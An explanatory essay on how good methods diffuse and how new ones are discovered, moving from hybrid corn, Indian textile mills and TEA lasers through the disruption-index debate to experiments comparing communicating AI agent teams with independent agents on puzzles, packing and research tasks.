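Players in the laboratory games could copy a recipe by looking it up, and MathWorks contestants could paste a rival's code. Diffusion is often much slower among farms, factories and research laboratories, which may need years to adopt a method even when others use it openly. Breakthroughs depend on exploration, the search for methods that nobody has yet. Comparisons between groups of AI agents and human culture often fail to separate diffusion from exploration, although a group could be good at one and poor at the other.

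### Why good methods spread unevenly

Hybrid corn grows from seed that breeders produce by crossing genetically different plants. It reached American farms on a commercial scale in the early 1930s and yielded 15 to 20% more than older varieties in most of the country. In parts of Iowa, farmers had planted a tenth of their corn land with it by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948.

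To compare regions, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the figures for each one:

share of corn land in hybrids = K / (1 + e^(−a − bt))

Here t is time in years, K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, b is the speed of adoption, and a sets the starting date. Adoption takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling if b is 1, and eight years if b is 0.5.

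Profit explained much of the difference in adoption speed. A 15% improvement adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels, but only three on land that yields 20. Farmers also noticed large gains sooner than small ones, and hardly any planted all their land with hybrids on the first try. Profit also affected the final level of adoption. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, adoption levelled off at 30 to 60% because hybrids were not profitable on the worst land.

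The South started late for a different reason. Corn that suits Iowa's growing season may do badly further south, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) describes hybrid corn as "an invention of a new method of innovating". Seed companies went first to the regions with the largest markets, and most experiment stations in the Southeast produced little of use until the mid-1940s. Southern farmers often adopted late because no suitable hybrid existed yet, rather than because they were slow to copy their neighbours.

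Griliches could only compare regions, and the regions with the best corn also had richer and better-educated farmers. He acknowledged that the effects of "poor corn" and "poor people" were hard to separate. His best counterexample to the idea that poverty explained slow adoption was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow although the farmers were not poor.

### A randomized trial in Indian textile mills

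A randomized trial avoids this problem, because chance decides who gets the new method. In 2008 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues began one with 17 textile firms near Mumbai that had 28 plants in total. The firms averaged about 270 employees, but their plants kept records that hardly anyone used. Before the trial, 93% of plants in the treatment group recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them.

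Consultants chose 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as routine machine maintenance and daily reviews of defects. They spent a month assessing the experimental plants in all 17 firms and gave each plant detailed recommendations. In 11 firms, chosen at random, they stayed another four months to help managers carry out the recommendations. The plants that got this extra help soon had about half as many defects. Within the first year, their output rose by 9.4% and their productivity by 16.6%, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials.

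The firms could have made these changes earlier, and J-PAL cautiously suggests that they didn't because they lacked information. Managers had never heard of some of the practices and did not believe that the familiar ones would raise profits. But information alone did not achieve much. Control plants, which received only the assessment and recommendations, increased their use of the 38 practices by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 38 points in treatment plants.

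*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that when the researchers returned in 2017, the treatment plants had lost 40% of their improvement in management practices, most often because a new plant manager had arrived. The treatment plants still used more of the practices than the control plants did, and output per worker was an estimated 35% higher in the treatment firms. That estimate is less solid than the original productivity figure because the researchers derived it from the number of looms per worker.

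Executives copied the practices to other plants in the same firm, and by 2017 those plants used about as many of them as the plants where the consultants had worked. Few practices spread between firms, and the researchers found no control firm that had learned from a treatment firm.

With only 17 firms, some of these differences may be due to chance, but the trial shows how much diffusion can achieve without new invention. It also gives little sign of a ratchet. Bloom and colleagues had considered whether better management might start a cycle of continuous improvement, but every plant in the treatment group scored lower in 2017 than in 2011. The firms did later adopt better marketing practices, which the consultants had not taught.

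### What a paper leaves out

Even experts who are eager to copy something can fail. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got one to work above about half that pressure. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried.

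The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Collins attributed this to tacit knowledge, know-how that people cannot fully put into words. The builders often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory tried to achieve that precision and failed. A British group that filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American group that used lengths of aluminium banister rail both succeeded completely.

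Secrecy also contributed to the failures, so tacit knowledge does not fully explain them. Some researchers said the early articles would have been more misleading than helpful. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but staff at an American laboratory who set out to follow it still began by telephoning its authors. After the call, the staff decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

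Tacit knowledge also makes it hard to check other people's results. A group in Moscow measured how long a small cylinder of sapphire keeps vibrating, and for about twenty years the best Western experiments could not reproduce the group's result. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes this partly to missing know-how. Until Western researchers succeeded in 1999, a failed replication could mean either that the Russian measurement was wrong or that the Western experimenters lacked the skill to repeat it.

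### Publication and credit for priority

Science still accumulates knowledge, and its institutions help. In *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'*, the economist Paul David describes research communities as networks in which ideas circulate, become accepted as reliable knowledge and combine into new ideas. Publication lets strangers use a result, and credit for being first gives scientists a reason to publish it.

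The desire for that credit can also lead scientists to withhold details. Collins found that the early articles on the TEA laser served mainly to establish priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that scientists publish enough to prove they have succeeded, but too little for a rival to repeat the work. Laboratories welcomed visitors and answered their questions truthfully, but some researchers admitted that they volunteered no information, and visitors often did not know what to ask.

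Because of competition, the laboratory that struggled with its electrodes lost perhaps six months and £2,000 on a problem that another British laboratory had already solved. Only one British laboratory helped everyone, and it was so far ahead that it had little to fear from the others. Agents under one operator have no such rivalry unless the operator creates it, for instance by rewarding each agent for its own rank.

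### Safe and risky research

Priority also affects what scientists choose to study, since they can earn credit by adding to an established topic or by opening a new one. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, examined this choice in nearly 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. They built a network of chemicals, linking two when an article mentioned both. Of the links made between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% repeated a known pair, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network.

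These proportions hardly changed over 25 years, even though the ratio of unexplored to known pairs rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most unexplored pairs are probably not worth studying, but Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were not taking full advantage of the opportunities to explore.

More novel work earned more citations on average, and its results were less predictable. The table shows the average number of citations for each kind of article. It also shows how likely each kind of project must be to succeed, relative to one that repeats known links, for a scientist to expect the same number of citations from both.

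| Kind of article | Average citations | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links only | 8.38 | 100% of the repeat rate |
| Makes a new link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 76% |
| Introduces a new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

For example, if 80% of the safe projects led to a publication, at least 52% of the projects with new chemicals (0.65 × 80%) would have to do so for the risk to pay off in citations. Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects succeed that often, but they could not check because failed projects leave no articles. If they are right, a scientist who only wants citations should choose safe projects.

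Some scientists take risks anyway, and Foster and colleagues suggest that they do so in the hope of exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links more often than typical scientists. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, since prize winners may also have had more money or better students, which would make risks easier to take.

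The programming contests showed a similar pattern, in which leaps rarely took the lead but brought far larger gains when they did. In both cases, individuals who do what is best for themselves may leave the group with too little exploration.

### Unusual combinations

Scientists can also take risks by combining ideas from distant fields. Researchers can detect this by looking at which journals a paper cites together. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) gives conventional pairs of journals high scores and unusual pairs negative ones. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA cited the *Journal of Geophysical Research* alongside the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, a pair that scores −26.7.

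But a breakthrough can also come from a paper that cites a conventional mix of journals, because the score describes where a paper's sources came from, not how the paper uses them. David Baltimore's paper on the transfer of genetic information between RNA and DNA drew on conventional biology journals, including a pair that scores 51. Baltimore later won a Nobel Prize for that work, as Watson and Crick did for theirs.

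### The disruption index

Another measure looks at what happens after publication. The disruption index, or CD index, assumes that if a work makes its predecessors obsolete, later papers will cite it without citing the sources it built on:

CD = (papers citing only the work − papers citing both it and its references) / (all papers citing either)

Suppose six later papers cite a work but none of its references, two cite both, and two cite only its references. The index is then (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. It runs from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every later paper cites only the work. Researchers usually count citations from the first five years after publication.

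In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reported in *Nature* that both had become much less disruptive over the decades. The finding came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* (2026).

Critics replied that much of the decline came from faulty records. If a database is missing the example work's reference list, the two papers that cite both the work and its references will seem to cite only the work, and the two that cite only its references will drop out of the count. The index then rises to 8/8, or 1, which is the maximum, even though the work is only moderately disruptive.

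Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 out of the original charts, though not out of the calculations. They inspected 100 papers and 100 patents with this score and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Entries with missing references became rarer as records improved, which lowered the average score. When they removed everything with a score of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

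Park, Leahey and Funk replied to their critics in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They removed papers without references from the critics' dataset and still found that disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical model to their original data, the predicted score fell by 0.082, nearly the difference between an average paper (0.040) and one that won a Nobel Prize (0.131).

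Park and colleagues also raised doubts about the critics' dataset. A fifth of the entries they could check were not research, and the dataset included *Curious George* picture books. Of the 100 papers the critics had inspected, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database used in the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. This weakens the claim that missing references explain the original result for papers. The critics had also analysed Web of Science data, but they lacked reference counts, so they had to remove every paper with a score of 1, including any that really were disruptive.

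*Nature* published both sides on August 12, 2026. The published critique's title says only that artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline, a more modest claim than the 2024 title made. But Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), where most of the critics work, still announced that almost the entire decline disappears. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, said the decline remains large and statistically significant.

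The index can also fall without any change in the papers themselves. As science grows and reference lists lengthen, more papers cite a work's references for reasons unrelated to the work. If 32 papers instead of two cited only the references in the example, the index would drop from 0.4 to 4/40, or 0.1. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) make this objection in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. According to The Economist, their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

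Other measures also point to a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report that innovation has become less disruptive. Many use similar citation data, so their findings are not all independent, and Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the paper that lists them. Studies that avoid citations are more useful. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. There are exceptions, such as AI research, where one study found that disruption rose after 2014.

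A decline in the average disruptiveness of papers would not necessarily mean fewer breakthroughs. One study found that as the literature grew, the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

It is also doubtful that the disruption index identifies breakthroughs at all. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33, or (2 − 1) / 3, when only three later papers cite it or its references. They also reanalysed data from a 2026 article in *Science* that reported that scientists do less disruptive work as they age. In those data, 57.5% of papers from Iraq and 56% of those from Nigeria had positive scores, compared with 26.9% from China. They argue that the index reflects citing habits,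 which differ between countries, fields and generations. A comparison of AI-written papers with human ones would have the same problem if agents chose references differently from humans.

### How long criticism can take

The dispute over the index shows how criticism works in science and how slow it can be. Park and his colleagues had published their code and some of their data, which helped the critics find the plotting error. Programmers fixed the software bug within months. The critics submitted their paper to *Nature* in 2023, but the journal didn't publish it for almost three years. By then, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel, other papers had cited the original study more than 1,000 times.

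During such a delay, other researchers may build on a result that turns out to be wrong. Agents that share a channel could exchange criticism in minutes, but speed would not have settled this argument, because the two sides still disagree about which records to count and which comparison is fair.

### People learning from machines

A strategy discovered by one kind of learner can also spread to another. In the reward-network experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, people learned from machines to accept early losses in order to reach a higher total score. A player who took three such losses could earn up to 2,650 points, while one who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000.

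In about five minutes of practice, a person tried six networks and a machine tried 1,000. The machines first found the obvious strategy of avoiding losses, and found the better one only with more training. People tried paths with three losses less often than a random player would have, so their dislike of losses kept them from finding the solution.

Later participants learned by demonstration, much as the laser builders did on their visits. They watched another player's moves, repeated them and then tried the same network themselves. In populations that had begun with machines, about 30 to 50% of people in each later generation wrote that accepting losses was worthwhile, while almost nobody in the all-human populations did. The next generation never saw these explanations, so the strategy must have spread through the demonstrations.

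Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery will change human practice only if people are unlikely to find it themselves, able to learn it, and able to see that it works better. Their pilot studies show that the range of such discoveries can be narrow, since people found simple strategies without help and could not learn those that required long, exact sequences of moves. In a 20-generation simulation, strategies that were hard to pass on failed to spread or last, even when machines had introduced them.

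The experiment made exploration easy for machines, because the networks were small enough to search by brute force. Outside the laboratory, the clearest examples of people learning from machines come from games. Go players have improved since AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the best human players, and chess grandmasters have learned ideas from an AI system after seeing only a few examples. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can. Scientists can use its predictions without learning how to make them, and Brinkmann and colleagues note that it has not yet given scientists new intuitions.

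## Small agent teams with a shared workspace, tested against agents working alone

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared communicating teams (team@k) with the best of equally many independent agents (best@k). It used newer agents and was better controlled than the MathWorks contests and the experiments with GPT-3.5 in Little Alchemy 2, neither of which compared groups with independent agents on an equal budget. (Jongho Park, who led this work, is not the Park of the disruption index.)

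The agents in a team run on the same language model, receive the same instructions and have no assigned roles or leader. They share files, including a message log that they can add to but not rewrite, a scoreboard and a list of failed ideas.

Each agent first claims a numbered slot by creating a folder with that number. The operating system lets only one agent create each folder, so no two agents can hold the same slot. The agent then writes down its planned approach and reads what the others have written. If an agent with a lower number has already chosen that approach, the newcomer has to pick another.

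An agent may adopt a teammate's method only if that method clearly beats its own on a measured and reproduced result, if its own approach is blocked, or if time is running out. Even then, it should keep at least one real difference. These rules are meant to prevent crowding, which held back the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy game.

Some of the teams' advantage over solo agents may come from general advice in the team prompt rather than from sharing. The prompt includes advice such as to keep working until time runs out and to switch to a very different approach after three attempts without progress. Park and colleagues describe it as an addition that team members receive on top of the task instructions.

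### Games that lone agents rarely finish

The main test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on a grid. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. Each game has six to ten levels, and later levels build on what a player learned in earlier ones. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fails at most of the games. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily, which would leave little room for teams to do better.

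For each of 25 games, the researchers ran 64 trials with a single agent and 20 with each team size. A team solved a game if any member cleared every level. Members played separate copies of the game, so an agent benefited from a teammate's discovery only after repeating the moves or applying the idea in its own copy.

The solo trials also supplied the figures for independent groups. If s of n solo trials succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k trials includes at least one success is

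best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, and the fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. In a game called FT09, 6 of the 64 solo agents succeeded and 58 failed. There are 41,664 ways to choose three of the 64 trials, and 30,856 of these contain only failures. The share with at least one success is therefore 1 − 30,856/41,664, or 25.9%. Teams of three solved the game in 90% of their trials.

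None of the 64 solo agents finished another game, LP85, so the best@5 estimate is zero. A lone agent could still have a small chance of finishing. If that chance were p, all 64 agents would fail with probability (1 − p)⁶⁴, which drops to 5% when p is about 4.6%. We can therefore be 95% confident that a lone agent's chance is below 4.6%, and that the chance of at least one success among five lone agents is below 21%. Teams of five finished LP85 in 65% of their 20 trials. That rate is uncertain too, but the low end of its 95% interval, about 41%, is nearly twice as high as 21%.

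| Game | Solo successes in 64 trials | best@5 | team@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 | 39.9% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 1 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 | 7.8% | 15% |
| Average over all 25 games | | 2.2% | 8.0% |

FT09 and LP85 account for 87% of the difference between the two averages. The gains in AR25 and SB26 could be luck, and no team of five finished any of the other 21 games. Teams did get further on average in 18 of the 25 games, and fell behind in the other seven by at most 0.85 of a level. For groups of three, the average solve rate was 4.6% with communication and 1.4% without.

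Park and colleagues also calculate that it would take 13 independent agents to match a team of three, and 33 to match a team of five. These numbers are less reliable than they look. In the calculation for 33 agents, the independent agents never solve LP85. They make up for it by solving AR25 and SB26 just over half the time, an estimate based on one successful solo trial in each. With two successes in each, the calculation would have given 21 agents, and with none, no number of independent agents would have matched the team.

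### Actions, tokens and time

Every agent was allowed the same number of actions in the games, but the teams used extra computation to read and write messages. The teams of five produced about 24 million output tokens (the word fragments that a language model generates), nearly twice as many as five independent agents. It is therefore fairer to compare a team of five with ten independent agents, which would solve about 3.9% of the games according to the same formula, less than half of the team's 8.0%. A team of three is more fairly compared with six independent agents, which would solve 2.6% compared with the team's 4.6%.

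Accounting for token use can change how teams compare with agents working alone. Park and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from August 2026 in which coordinating agents found more software vulnerabilities than independent agents, but also used more tokens and searched more widely. Within the area that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

In the games, teams did better than independent agents only after about 400,000 output tokens per agent. Before that, teams were behind because they first had to spend effort on coordination, and because the software made fast team members wait for slow ones.

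Park and colleagues then tested a lone agent with a whole team's action budget on LP85 and SB26. Earlier experiments with groups often lacked this control. The lone agent never finished SB26, while teams of five finished it in 15% of trials. On LP85, the lone agent's success rate peaked at 10%, while the teams still had a 90% success rate on level 5.

The lone agent seems to have got stuck rather than run out of actions. On LP85, groups of five independent agents started with a success rate of 72%, which implies that each agent had roughly a 22% chance of success. The lone agent had five times as many actions as each of those agents, but its success rate was below 22%.

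A team's budget could also be too small. When five agents shared one agent's normal budget, none got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of SB26, and a lone agent with the same total budget did better. The researchers had picked these two games because communication helped in them, so we cannot tell from these results how often a team would beat a lone agent with an equal budget.

Team members also played more efficiently. ARC-AGI-3's official score is higher for agents that need few actions compared with people. The average solo agent scored 3.8%, while the average member of a five-agent team scored 8.9%, about the same as the best of five independent agents. Good methods evidently spread within the teams, and the teams' results did not depend on one exceptional member.

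### How three agents improved a packing program

Polyominoes are shapes made of connected squares, like the pieces in Tetris. In a task from Frontier-CS, a collection of hard programming problems, agents write a program that packs up to 10,000 polyominoes into as small a rectangle as possible. A scoring service runs the program on 70 hidden cases, allowing two seconds for each, and returns the average share of the rectangle that the pieces cover. Agents can submit new versions as often as they like.

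Park and colleagues ran 60 solo agents and 20 teams of three for three hours each, a total of 180 agent-hours per side. The best solo agent reached 0.883 and the best team 0.945, even though each team had only the same processors and memory as one solo agent. The previous record was 0.894.

The log of the best team shows how its program developed:

1. Agent 1 packed the pieces in rows, then along the upper edge of the pieces already in place. Agent 2 put each piece in the lowest free position. Progress stalled near 0.80, because these methods left enclosed gaps that later pieces could not fill.
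2. Agent 1 identified the problem and proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares. Its own program for this was slow, and the score hardly moved for half an hour.
3. Agent 2 read the proposal in the log and wrote a new program without looking at Agent 1's code. After it made the program more efficient, the score rose to almost 0.87.
4. Agent 2 then made the program compare every orientation of each piece. It managed to do this within the two-second limit, and the score passed 0.90.
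5. Agent 3 counted the walls of the rectangle as well as occupied squares, so that pieces also fitted snugly into edges and corners. With some further refinements, the team reached 0.945.

This lineage is short but well documented. Agent 3 improved a rule that Agent 1 had proposed and Agent 2 had made practical. Agent 2 had only a description of Agent 1's idea, so it had to build its own version, which worked better than the original.

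The lineage does not prove that the solution required three agents. The best solo agent also tried to maximize contact between pieces, though it got less far in three hours. Some other teams considered comparing all orientations but had trouble with the time limit. The lineage comes from the most successful of 20 team runs, so it shows what a team can do but may not be typical.

Longer runs gave similar results. In up to 72 hours, the better of two four-agent teams reached 0.910 with Sonnet 4.6 and 0.922 with the stronger Opus 4.6. The best of 12 solo agents reached 0.891 and 0.893, respectively. The solo agents had more total agent-hours available, so a larger budget does not explain the teams' higher scores. But two teams per model is a very small sample, and the researchers show only the best run for teams and for solo agents. One three-hour team also beat all the longer-running teams,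 which suggests that luck has a large effect on the scores.

A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents also set a record for compressing a program that recognizes handwritten digits. The program had to correctly classify at least 99.4% of the images in MNIST, a standard test set. After 96 hours, the team's program was 1,957 bytes long. The best program from four agents working independently was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461. Park and colleagues ran only one such team. They also produced the human solution themselves, by compressing an open-source model, so it does not come from a competition to write the smallest program.

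The team's program classified 9,941 of the 10,000 test images correctly, one more than it needed. The agents never saw these images, but they could check programs against them repeatedly and reject any that fell short. This favours programs that happen to do well on these images, so accuracy on new digits could be slightly below 99.4%.

### Verified progress sharing

Park and colleagues attribute the gains to what they call verified progress sharing. Once a verifier confirms one agent's improvement, every other agent can continue from there. Agents working alone each have to find the whole sequence of improvements themselves.

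Suppose a task has two stages. Agent 1 would need one hour for the first stage and nine for the second, while Agent 2 would need eight and two. Working separately, both agents take ten hours. If they share each improvement, Agent 1 solves the first stage in one hour, Agent 2 solves the second in two, and the team finishes in three. In general,

time for independent agents = the smallest of the agents' total times

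time for a team = the sum of the fastest times at each stage

The gap can grow quickly with the number of stages. The researchers assume that each agent's search time at each stage is random and that an agent is always equally likely to succeed in the next minute, however long it has been searching. They then give k agents a fraction α of the time that one agent would need on average for all m stages. If α is less than 1 but more than 1/k, the chances of finishing satisfy

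team: at least 1 − e^(−m·I(kα))

independent agents: at most k·e^(−m·I(α))

where I(a) = a − 1 − ln a. With 20 stages, five agents and half the average time, m is 20, k is 5 and α is 0.5. The team then finishes with a probability above 99.99%, while the chance that any of the independent agents finishes is at most about 10.5%. With only one stage, the two arrangements are equally fast because there is no intermediate progress to share.

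Crowding reduces the benefit because the formula counts agents that search in the same way as one agent. In the example, the team of five needs at least three separate lines of search to keep its high chance of success. The model also assumes that the verifier is reliable and that agents can copy an improvement without losing any of it.

In this model, however, a team has no advantage over one agent with the whole budget. Five agents finish in a fifth of the time on average, so they use the same number of agent-hours. In the earlier six-step example, the lone agent with a notebook even needed fewer attempts. The model can explain why teams beat independent agents, but not why an agent with five times as many actions did so badly in LP85.

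### When agents cannot check their progress

Communication did not help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Teams of two solved 60.7% of the tasks and pairs of independent agents solved 62.4%, a difference of one or two tasks. A single agent solved 52.5%.

Park and colleagues attribute this to a lack of reliable feedback, since the official verifier runs only after the agents have finished. Some tasks come with a partial test. In a mailing-list task, for instance, agents could test whether people could subscribe, but not whether announcements reached them. The comparison also favoured the independent pairs, which succeeded if either of their two final results was correct, while a team could submit only one result.

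The same explanation may apply to many disappointing experiments with debate, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Park and colleagues cite Smit and colleagues (2024) and Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that debate often does no better than one model reasoning step by step, although it uses much more computation. They also cite Pappu and colleagues (2026), whose teams compromised between expert and non-expert judgments and could do worse than their best member even when they knew who it was. Without a score, agents have no good way to tell whether a teammate's answer is better than theirs, and may give up a right answer for a wrong one.

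This account is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly. Terminal-Bench differs from the packing task in many ways besides the verifier. A stronger test would keep the packing task and hide the scores until the end. If sharing verified progress is the main cause of the teams' advantage, most of that advantage should then disappear.

Agents can also misunderstand one another. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on small mazes. An agent working alone received two maps that each hid about half of the maze and together showed all of it. In the paired version, two copies of the model received one map each and had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone, even though each pair had the same information as the lone agent. In one failed attempt, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row and column, and its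 partner read them as column and row.

We can't use the mazes to compare team@k with best@k, because neither partner had enough information to plan a route alone. But the results do show that conversation causes copying loss even between identical models. Agents that exchange working code avoid much of this loss. The models in the study include GPT-5 and Grok 3, which are more than a year old, so current models may understand each other better.

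### CORAL

Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had already compared communicating agents with independent ones in *CORAL*. Their system gives agents a shared folder of past attempts, notes and reusable procedures. It also reminds them to write notes and, after five attempts without progress, to try something fundamentally different.

One task, taken from a take-home test that Anthropic had published, was to make a short program run in as few processor cycles as possible. A team of four agents running Claude Opus 4.6 got it down to 1,103 cycles, compared with 1,350 for a single agent. This is weak evidence that sharing helped, since the team tested 596 versions and the single agent only 56. But Qu and colleagues also compared teams of four with the best of four independent agents on three tasks, and the teams won on all three. The independent agents could keep their own notes, so this comparison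 comes close to isolating what team members gained from each other. The prompts still differed, because only team members were told to see themselves as colleagues and learn from one another.

In the processor task, about 36% of attempts started from another agent's program, and these produced 66% of the new records. They set a record 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for other attempts. Some of this difference would arise even if other agents' ideas had no special value, because an agent has most reason to start from a teammate's program when that program is in the lead, and a small improvement to the leading program is enough to set a record.

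A written record also helps an agent working alone, so some of its benefit is not cultural. In another test, Qu and colleagues stopped a lone agent from writing notes and procedures, and its result on the processor task worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601.

CORAL also set the packing record of 0.894 that Park and colleagues' agent teams later beat. CORAL's agents could search the web during that run, and they reached 0.842 without it. The later teams had no internet access.

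Sharing does not reliably prevent duplicated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), which proposes a rival system, describes a CORAL run on libexpat, software that reads structured documents. Two agents wrote the same two features within 13 minutes, and neither second version raised the best score. In the first case, one agent had read the log before the other submitted its work and did not look again. In the second, one agent had announced its plan in a note, but the other would have had to reread the note to see it. CORAL still labelled both duplicates as improvements because it compared each with the program it was built from, not with the group's best. The claimed slots in Park and colleagues' experiments address this problem only for the agents' initial choice of approach.

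### AutoScientists

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, studied a larger and more organized group of nine agents. Three analyse results and propose experiments, and the other six run them. The agents discuss proposals on a forum before testing them, keep a list of failed directions and form new teams when progress stalls.

On 24 biomedical tasks, the group did better on average than 74.4% of the entries on public leaderboards, compared with 66.1% for a single agent called Autoresearch. In a separate task to improve the training of a small language model, the group needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took Autoresearch 65. When both continued from a model that the group had already improved, the group recorded seven further improvements in 93 experiments, although one was only a new measurement of the starting model's score. Autoresearch made no improvements in 100 experiments.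 Both sides had the same budget for experiments in these comparisons, but the group used more tokens to decide which experiments to run.

Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the two changes most relevant to sharing. Without feedback, agents could still see the shared results but could not comment on them. In the last column, agents had neither comments nor shared records, and each worked alone.

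| Task | Full system | No feedback | Neither feedback nor shared records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks the hERG heart channel (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

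The full system beat isolated agents on all four tasks, though the margins varied widely. On the two drug tasks, agents that shared records without discussing them did worse than agents that shared nothing. Perhaps the shared records led all the agents in the same direction and none of them objected. The differences could also be noise, because the table gives only one figure for each condition. The condition in the last column removes both feedback and records, so the experiment does not show what shared records would contribute by themselves.

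Gao and colleagues did test one discovery on far more data than was used to develop it. The agents had improved a method for predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, using data from one experiment on the coronavirus spike protein. The researchers then applied the method, without further changes, to all 217 datasets in a standard collection. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings of the protein variants rose from 0.657 to 0.700, but the average error in predicting their exact values also rose slightly.

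That result is good evidence that the improvement was real, but not that it required sharing. On the original dataset, over three runs each with the same number of experiments, the group averaged 0.838 and the single agent averaged 0.809. Both improved on the starting method, which scored 0.747.

### Starting again with only the best solution

The lone agent's poor result in LP85 may be partly due to its long memory. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that agents become more conservative as their record of past work grows. In one programming contest problem, team members' typical code change shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and they used about a quarter as many tokens for reasoning. On the same processor task that CORAL used, 532 of the lone agents' 763 turns produced no new program.

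As a simple remedy, the researchers periodically deleted everything except the best program so far and let new agents continue from it. They tested this on groups that had stopped improving on the contest problem, giving each agent another 30 proposals. A team of four that kept its history improved by 1.4%, while a team that restarted from its best program improved by 9.2%. Restarting also helped agents that did not communicate. A lone agent gained 4.5% instead of 1.6%, and four parallel agents gained 7.0% instead of 1.9%.

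Sharing made less difference on this problem. The parallel agents had started from a better program and were still slightly ahead after the restart, scoring about 1.05 million points to the team's 1.04 million. Tan and colleagues also compared teams and parallel agents before any restart, at equal cost. The teams led by 13% on one Frontier-CS task and were slightly behind on the contest problem. Later in the runs, the teams did better than parallel agents on all four tasks, but by then only the teams had been restarting, so these results do not isolate the effect of communication.

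A restart is like a change of generation, in which newcomers inherit a product without its history. Unlike the students in the totem-pole game, the new agents don't have to rebuild anything first.

The benefit of forgetting seems to conflict with CORAL's results, in which notes about earlier attempts helped a lone agent. On the processor task, Tan and colleagues' best team reached 1,077 cycles with periodic forgetting, while CORAL's team reached 1,103 while keeping its notes throughout. The two teams used different models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 respectively, so we can't tell from these figures which practice is better. Notes may help at first and hinder later, in which case a team would do best to keep them between restarts and discard them when progress stops.

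## EinsteinArena: unrelated agents working on open mathematical problems in public

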